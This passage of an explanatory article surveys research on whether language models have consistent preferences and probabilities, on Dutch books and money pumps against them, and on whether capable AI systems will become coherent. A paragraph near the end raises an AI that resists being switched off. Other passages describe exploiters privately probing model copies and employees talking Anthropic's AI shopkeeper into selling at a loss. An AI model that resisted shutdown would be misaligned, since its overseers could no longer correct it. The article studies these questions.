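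These scores describe snap judgements, because the models had no chance to reason before answering. Further training can also change them. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen attitude to risk, its score for ignoring position rose from 0.836 to about 0.99. But with one of the two attitudes they tried, its score for avoiding cycles fell from 0.994 to 0.958.

The order in which options are presented can also affect whether a model's choices form a cycle. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models rank seven moral principles consistently, using violations of different severity and presenting each pair of situations in both orders. In the four most severe groups, Llama 4's choices failed to fit any ranking in seven of eight tests. In one group, its choices fitted a ranking with the situations in one order but formed a cycle when the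 order was reversed. Although Llama 4 failed almost all of these tests, each failure involved only one or two of the 35 possible triples of principles, so cycles made up about 3% of triples overall.

### Budgets and bets

Models score fairly well on economists' measures of consistency. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) calculated Afriat's efficiency index for four models, with 100 simulations each for choices about risk and about sharing money. All four scored higher than simulated random choosers. The GPT and DeepSeek models scored above the usual human range, while Llama did worse than people on risk. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

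Researchers can also test a model's probabilities by looking for Dutch books. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

- The same event under two descriptions, which should have the same probability. If a model gives "an even number" on a die a probability of 0.50 and "a 2, 4 or 6" 0.55, someone can sell it a $1 bet on the second description, buy one on the first, and make a sure 5 cents.
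- Events that contain one another. Rain on Saturday can't be more likely than rain at some point during the weekend.
- An event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 1.

The test with two descriptions shows how sensitivity to presentation can cause a sure loss without any preference cycle.

A model's forecasts can also conflict over time, which exposes it to the kind of scheme the bookmaker used on the football fan. Suppose a model gives a team a 60% chance of winning. It also thinks tonight's injury news is equally likely to be good or bad, and it will move to 70% after good news and 30% after bad. Its average forecast tonight will therefore be 50%. Someone can charge the model 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the team wins, then buy the bet back tonight at the model's new price. If the model also bets them 20 cents at even odds that the news will be bad, it loses 10 cents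 in total whether the news is good or bad.

| News | Model's result on the team bet | Model's result on the news bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +10 cents | −20 cents | −10 cents |
| Bad | −30 cents | +20 cents | −10 cents |

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the most a model can be certain to lose this way if it can't bet more than it has. The limit is D/(1 + D) of its starting wealth, where D is the distance between its current forecast and its average later forecast. Here D is 0.1, so the limit is about 9%. Either forecast could still be accurate, because the formula measures only how inconsistent they are with each other.

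Such calculations show how much someone could take from a model, as the money pump index does for shoppers. According to *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar calculated Dutch books against language models in 2026 purely as a measurement. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proposes training models against an opponent that searches for profitable bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper on correcting models' vulnerability to Dutch books and money pumps.

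### The "hot mess" hypothesis

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He had asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, other creatures and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group had ranked them as more intelligent. These rankings were based on impressions, though, and people may find it harder to see what a complicated organisation is trying to do.

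Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced impressions with a measurement. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Variance is how much a model's answers scatter around their own average, and bias is how far that average is from the right answer. If the right answer is 100, a model that always answers 110 has an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has an incoherence of 1. Both have a mean squared error of 100.

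This score measures variation between runs, so a model with the same preference cycle in every run would score 0, while a model that always pursues the same goal but makes random errors could score close to 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared repeated attempts at the same task. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts, although these were about as successful as the shorter ones.

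The effect of model size depends on task difficulty. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the share of their error that came from variance fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did.

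A rising share doesn't mean that a model is becoming more erratic. The next table uses invented numbers.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 64 | 36 | 100 | 36% |
| Larger model | 4 | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Larger model, averaging four answers | 4 | 3 | 7 | 43% |

The larger model's variance is a third of the smaller one's, but variance makes up twice as large a share of its error because bias fell even more. The larger model is still the better one to rely on.

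The simplest remedy, shown in the last row, is to average independent answers. This divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged, which Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini for groups of up to 32 answers. Setting a larger budget for reasoning also reduced the share slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. But an agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because some actions can't be undone. It can choose the best of several drafts of an email, for example, but only before sending one.

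Variance makes an agent perform worse because it is part of the error. This can happen even when the agent's preferences are perfectly consistent, just as a good archer with shaky hands can miss a target she wants to hit.

### An AI shopkeeper that lost money

The clearest losses in actual trade come from a small self-service store at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of it for a month in 2025. They told the model to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, in instructions that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

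Claude lost money running a store, where it gave discounts and sold goods for less than it had paid, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) adds that employees goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

These losses fit weak resistance to pressure, and perhaps poor attention to costs, better than a preference cycle. A shop that buys a cube for 50 and sells it for 40 does seem to value the same cube at 50 or more on one day and at 40 or less on another, like Alice with her apples and oranges. But the model had a single goal, and customers talked it into acting against that goal. Even if its ranking of products had been perfectly consistent, an employee might still have persuaded it to sell a cube cheaply.

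The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, partly supports this diagnosis. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the shop profitable, although people could still manipulate it. Exploitable agents can therefore still make money if most of their customers are honest. Anthropic changed both the models and the tools, so we can't tell which mattered more.

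Microsoft's simulated market for AI agents allows more controlled tests. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for invented consumers and businesses search for each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The paper measures how much consumers gain and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. A consumer's agent could do badly in such a market because of a poor search, a seller's false claim or the order in which offers arrive. Rerunning the market with the same offers in a different order would isolate the effect of order, and removing false claims would isolate the effect of deception. To attribute the poor result to a preference cycle, researchers would have to find a cycle in the agent's choices and show that its trades followed it.

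### Do inconsistent models do worse work?

No study seems to have shown that inconsistent preferences make a model worse at a task. The closest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who found that models with higher MMLU scores have fewer preference cycles. But larger models have had more training of every kind, which could both raise their scores and reduce their cycles. In experiments by Hägele and colleagues, attempts with more variance in their errors were about as accurate as the rest.

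It is also unclear how much models' stated preferences affect what they do. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But choosing an outcome is different from working towards it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. It estimated each model's ranking of outcomes, then gave the model pairs of tasks that differed only in whether success would bring about an outcome it ranked high or one it ranked low. Other models judged the results without knowing which was which, and the work was no better when the outcome at stake was the higher-ranked one.

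If a model's stated preferences don't affect its work, cycles in those preferences may not affect it either. The cycles would matter mainly when someone asks the model to choose, as in the investment decisions that Buchanan and Foster studied.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) proposes a test that comes closer to measuring losses. Researchers give a model a problem with a clear objective and several resources, and ask it to choose between units of different resources. If its choices form a cycle, they ask whether it would change its preferences to remove the cycle. Because the problem has a clear objective, they could also let the model trade the resources with and without the cycle, and compare how well it solves the problem. The difference would be a direct estimate of how much the cycle hurt the model's performance.

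## How much inconsistency could a highly capable AI system afford?

Some writers on AI expect the inconsistencies in today's language models to disappear as systems become more capable, because a capable system wouldn't leave itself open to a sure loss. If they are right, a highly capable system could tolerate almost no inconsistency.

### The case for almost none

In an early version of the argument, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) claimed that self-improving AI systems of any design would try to approximate rational economic behaviour. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that competition between firms and between species already pushes agents towards such behaviour, but only by penalising weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting.

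Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to go further, because it can examine its own design for every possible vulnerability. It would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

Yudkowsky defends a more cautious version in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He argues that an agent can become more coherent without knowing any theorems. If it spends $150 on three taxi rides and ends up where it began, it may notice the waste, or its programmers may, and either could change how it chooses. Strong enough pressure of this kind should remove any wasteful behaviour that has a better, easily computed alternative. Yudkowsky doesn't predict perfect coherence, which he thinks would take too much computation for any real agent.

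Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, turns these ideas into an explicit argument and then rejects it. The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do creative, scientific, economic, political and military thinking at least roughly as well as humans. It has three steps:

1. If an agent violates an axiom of expected utility theory, someone could offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
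2. AGI will not be exploitable in this way, because developers, competition and AI tools will all have helped to make it competent.
3. AGI will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if it were maximising expected utility.

The first step fails for continuity. An agent that won't accept even a tiny risk of some terrible outcome might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of it, and also a penny to avoid a 0.01% chance. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each penny reduces the risk. Bales also doubts that such preferences are easy to exploit. If a stranger promises the agent infinite value for £100, the agent still has to consider whether he is lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere. Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the step also fails for completeness when the agent is an AI, though Bales suspects that it holds.

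### What full immunity is worth

Bales's objection to the second step matters more here because it concerns costs and benefits. An agent gains nothing from protecting itself against an exploiter who never appears, and an exploiter would have to know the AGI's preferences and be able to supply what it wants. An agent could also lose money by trading around a preference cycle by chance, but Bales argues that this is a reason to remove only the cycles likely to come up naturally.

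Coherent preferences also don't protect an agent from most of the ways people take advantage of one another, such as lying, trading on better information, and threatening force. An exploiter who can't use a preference cycle may use one of these methods instead. For instance, the employees who got Anthropic's AI shopkeeper to sell tungsten cubes at a loss seem to have needed only persuasion.

Immunity also takes effort that developers could put into something else, such as improving the system's understanding of financial markets, which would protect it from better-informed investors. Exact coherence can require more computing power than any agent has, but Bales doesn't treat this limit as decisive, because an agent can approximate coherence.

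Third, repairing inconsistent preferences can work against the agent's own aims. Suppose an AGI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it helps train a successor with consistent preferences. The successor can't hold all three of these preferences, so suppose it prefers A to C instead. It will pay to swap C for A. Because the AGI prefers C to A, the successor has paid to make things worse by the AGI's standards.

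How much this matters depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose the successor pays 1 unit for this swap 100 times a year, while without the repair a money pump would have taken 3 units twice a year. The repair then saves 6 units but adds 100 units of spending that the AGI considers harmful. The AGI could reduce this spending by reversing whichever of the three preferences comes up least often.

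Bales also points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, as in Condorcet's paradox. Companies compete fiercely yet keep this system, presumably because the cycles do little harm or because voting has other benefits. Bales treats the comparison as suggestive rather than decisive. One difference is that a board can refuse to reopen a settled question, while an AI agent that has to respond to every offer might not be able to.

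Bales concludes that full immunity to exploitation is probably not worth what it takes to achieve. He thinks a weaker prediction is plausible: pressure to be competent will bring AGI closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it often faces, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. Developers apply much of this pressure during training, so a system may also be more consistent in situations that resemble its training than in unfamiliar ones.

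### When would losses change the agent?

Even a serious risk of exploitation doesn't guarantee that an agent will become more consistent. *AI prediction case study 5* makes this objection to Omohundro, pointing out that a theorem about which agents are exploitable doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to maximise expected utility. Katja Grace's page for AI Impacts lists the conditions that would have to hold, roughly, for possible losses to change an agent without outside intervention:

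- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become coherent.
- The agent is in a position to change its own preferences.

The third condition could fail because an agent that approved of every trade in a money pump might infer that losing the money was good, since the loss is equivalent to those trades combined.

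*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives an example we can use to test the conditions. An AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then gets $1 off by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than for the original membership, and can't go to the morning classes.

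Bales and Grace both accept that any behaviour fits some utility function, so an outsider could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals. But Grace argues that this doesn't remove the pressure to change. If the assistant really prefers its user to have more money and a better membership, it is giving away money by its own standards.

The assistant may still not change. It could fail the first condition if it judges each deal separately, and the fourth if it can't retrain itself. But its developer may be able to retrain it, and Grace also mentions developers' incentives and competition from more coherent agents as ways losses could lead to more coherent AI. One user loses only $52 a year, which might not be worth anyone's attention. If the assistant makes the same purchases for 100,000 people, they lose $5.2 million a year in total, and the developer has a much stronger reason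 to look for the cause.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is in general. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't been enough to make humans coherent. But this is weak evidence about AI, because the strength of the pressure also depends on how hard it is for an agent to change, and retraining a model may be much easier than changing a species.

### Coherent as far as we can tell

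Defenders of the prediction can accept most of this, because they don't need full coherence. Yudkowsky claims only that an advanced agent will appear coherent to humans. The agent should be able to easily find and remove any inconsistency that is simple enough for people to predict. An inconsistency large enough for people to care about should also do enough damage to be worth removing.

He gives an example of an inconsistency that might remain. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement a 40% chance of being true. When asked about that statement together with a second one, it gives a 50% chance that both are true, because the second suggests a way to prove the first. The answers are inconsistent, since both statements can't be more likely to be true than the first alone. Someone reading both answers could point out the inconsistency, but probably couldn't have predicted where it would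 occur.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* similarly argues that if a powerful AI goes in circles only because avoiding them is too hard to compute, people won't be able to see the circles either. A commenter on *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a forum post about Bales's paper, makes a similar point about chess. A poor player may have no better way to predict an above-average player than to expect good moves. The stronger player might have many weaknesses, but the poor player can't use them without being able to find them.

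This is a good reply to Bales if the question is how people should model an AI they can't outwit. But it is compatible with the AI having any number of inconsistencies that people can't find. An AI that trades only with humans needs to remove the weaknesses that humans can find, while one that trades with equally capable AI systems may have to remove many more.

Yudkowsky also allows for inconsistencies that people can predict but that do the agent no harm, so removing them isn't worth even a little computing power. Today's models already have some, such as choosing between two identical investments by their position on the list.

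The prediction may need even less than this. Some people who expect AI to be coherent mainly worry that we will rely on its inconsistencies to control it, for instance to get it to accept being switched off. For that worry to be justified, the AI only needs to be coherent in practice about the few choices that matter most to its goals. It could still have thousands of preference cycles about minor matters such as pizza toppings.

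### A break-even example

As an invented example, suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a year. Exploiters profit from one in 10,000 of them, and the system loses 2 units each time, or 200 units a year. If removing all its inconsistencies would use 5,000 units a year, the repair isn't worth making.

Now suppose exploiters can find the system's weaknesses by testing identical copies of it, and they profit from one decision in 100. The system loses 20,000 units a year, so the repair saves four times what it costs.

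The break-even point is where

exploited share of decisions × decisions per year × loss per exploited decision = yearly cost of the repair

With these figures, the repair is worthwhile if exploiters profit from more than one in 400 decisions. If spending 5,000 units once were enough for ten years, the threshold would fall to one in 4,000.

The developer may not need a full repair. Suppose a patch that costs 100 units a year removes one preference cycle and, with it, 90% of the losses. The table shows the cost of each measure plus the losses that remain.

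| | One in 10,000 exploited | One in 100 exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 20,000 |
| Patch the exploited cycle | 120 | 2,100 |
| Remove all inconsistencies | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The patch is the best choice in both columns. When the patch is available, the full repair is the best choice only if exploiters profit from more than about one decision in 40.

But exploiters might respond to a patch by looking for another cycle. Suppose they would take 20,000 units a year if nobody stopped them, and they find a new cycle at the start of every month. Each patch costs 100 units and stops the latest cycle completely. If the developer needs three days to make each patch, the system loses about 2,000 units a year before the patches are ready, and the total cost is 3,200. If each patch takes 15 days, the total is 11,200, so the full repair is cheaper.

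They might also turn to fraud, as Bales suggests. If they can recover half of the 20,000 units by lying to the system, a full repair saves only 10,000, which is still more than it costs. If they can recover 80%, the repair saves only 4,000 and is no longer worth making.

High stakes can justify a repair even when exploitation is very unlikely. If a single cycle could cost the system 10 million units, spending 5,000 to remove the cycle is worthwhile as long as the chance of that loss is above 1 in 2,000. This supports the weaker prediction that capable systems will be coherent about what matters most to them.

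### What copying and probing change

The rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100 is an assumption, but copying could plausibly have a large effect. Suppose the million decisions come from 1,000 identical copies, each making 1,000 decisions a year. An exploiter has to make 10,000 test offers to find a profitable cycle. At 0.1 units per offer, the search costs him 1,000 units, and he can then take 20 units from each copy.

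With only one copy, he would lose 980 units, so he wouldn't bother. With 50 copies he would break even, and with 1,000 he would take 20,000 units and make a profit of 19,000. Each copy's preferences are equally inconsistent in all three cases.

Probing an AI can also be easier than probing a person. Someone who receives a hundred strange offers will become suspicious, but a model that keeps no memory between conversations won't detect the pattern if each offer comes in a new conversation. Bales suggests that an exploiter might get access to an AGI's source code, which might make some kinds of exploitation more likely, but he doesn't explore this further. An exploiter with a copy of the system could test it in private, so its developer would have no record of the failed attempts.

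Copying also helps the developer. One repair costs 5,000 units and covers all 1,000 copies, or 5 units each, whereas the developer of a single system would spend 5,000 units to save 20. The developer can also use losses in a few copies to protect the rest. If the developer monitors every copy and stops the trades after ten have lost 20 units each, the exploiter takes only 200 units, which doesn't cover the cost of his search.

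Copying can increase the losses from a system's inconsistencies and make them easier to remove. Both effects reduce the amount of inconsistency the system can tolerate, but they depend on the copies behaving alike. If copies respond differently to the same offer because of earlier instructions or random variation, a cycle of offers that exploits one copy may fail on the next.

### Can a developer patch the weak spots?

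The best evidence on patches comes from small language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports experiments in which a trader bet against the models' stated probabilities. The trader could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked by exploiting inconsistencies between the probabilities a model gave for a statement and its negation, or for the same question in different formats.

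Training a model against this trader reduced the profit from negations about a hundredfold. In half of the runs, though, the model ended up giving uninformative answers. A model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5, for instance, is safe from bets on a statement and its negation. Adding a reward for well-calibrated probabilities to the training objective solved this problem without making the model less accurate at its tasks.

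The patch also worked on a phrasing of negation that the model hadn't seen in training, although part of the improvement was specific to the wording. This is encouraging for developers who worry that exploiters will move from one weakness to the next. But in the largest model, very low incoherence came with almost complete confidence on most questions. If a model is certain of false answers, an exploiter who knows the right ones can take far more than 15 cents on the dollar. The experiments were also limited to probabilities, so they don't show whether similar training would remove preference cycles without side effects.

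### Which numbers are missing?

There seems to be no published estimate of how much incoherence a capable AI system could tolerate, and hardly any data on the inputs to the break-even calculation:

- How often exploiters would profit from an AI's inconsistencies. Tests can show how many cycles a model has, but not how many people would find and use them.
- How much each exploited decision would cost. This depends on what the system controls and on how quickly someone notices the loss.
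- How much it would cost to find and remove inconsistencies, including any harm to the system's other abilities.
- How much exploiters could recover by switching to fraud or some other method.

The first is the most uncertain. In the example, changing it by a factor of 100 reversed the decision about the full repair, and copying alone might change it by that much.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* comes closest to an estimate. It gives a formula for the largest sure loss that someone could impose on a model, but not the chance that this will happen. It also proposes a test, called action coherence, of whether a model's incoherence changes what it does. For example, an agent choosing between two surveys will still buy the better one if its inconsistent forecasts make it overestimate the value of both by 10 units. If it overestimates only the worse survey, it may buy that one instead.

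The paper's experiments used models that choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas for the value of new data always agree for a coherent model, but they led to different choices in a substantial share of cases for every approximate model in the study, so incoherence often affected what the model did. The harm from these disagreements depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. A developer therefore can't determine how much incoherence a system can tolerate by measuring incoherence alone.
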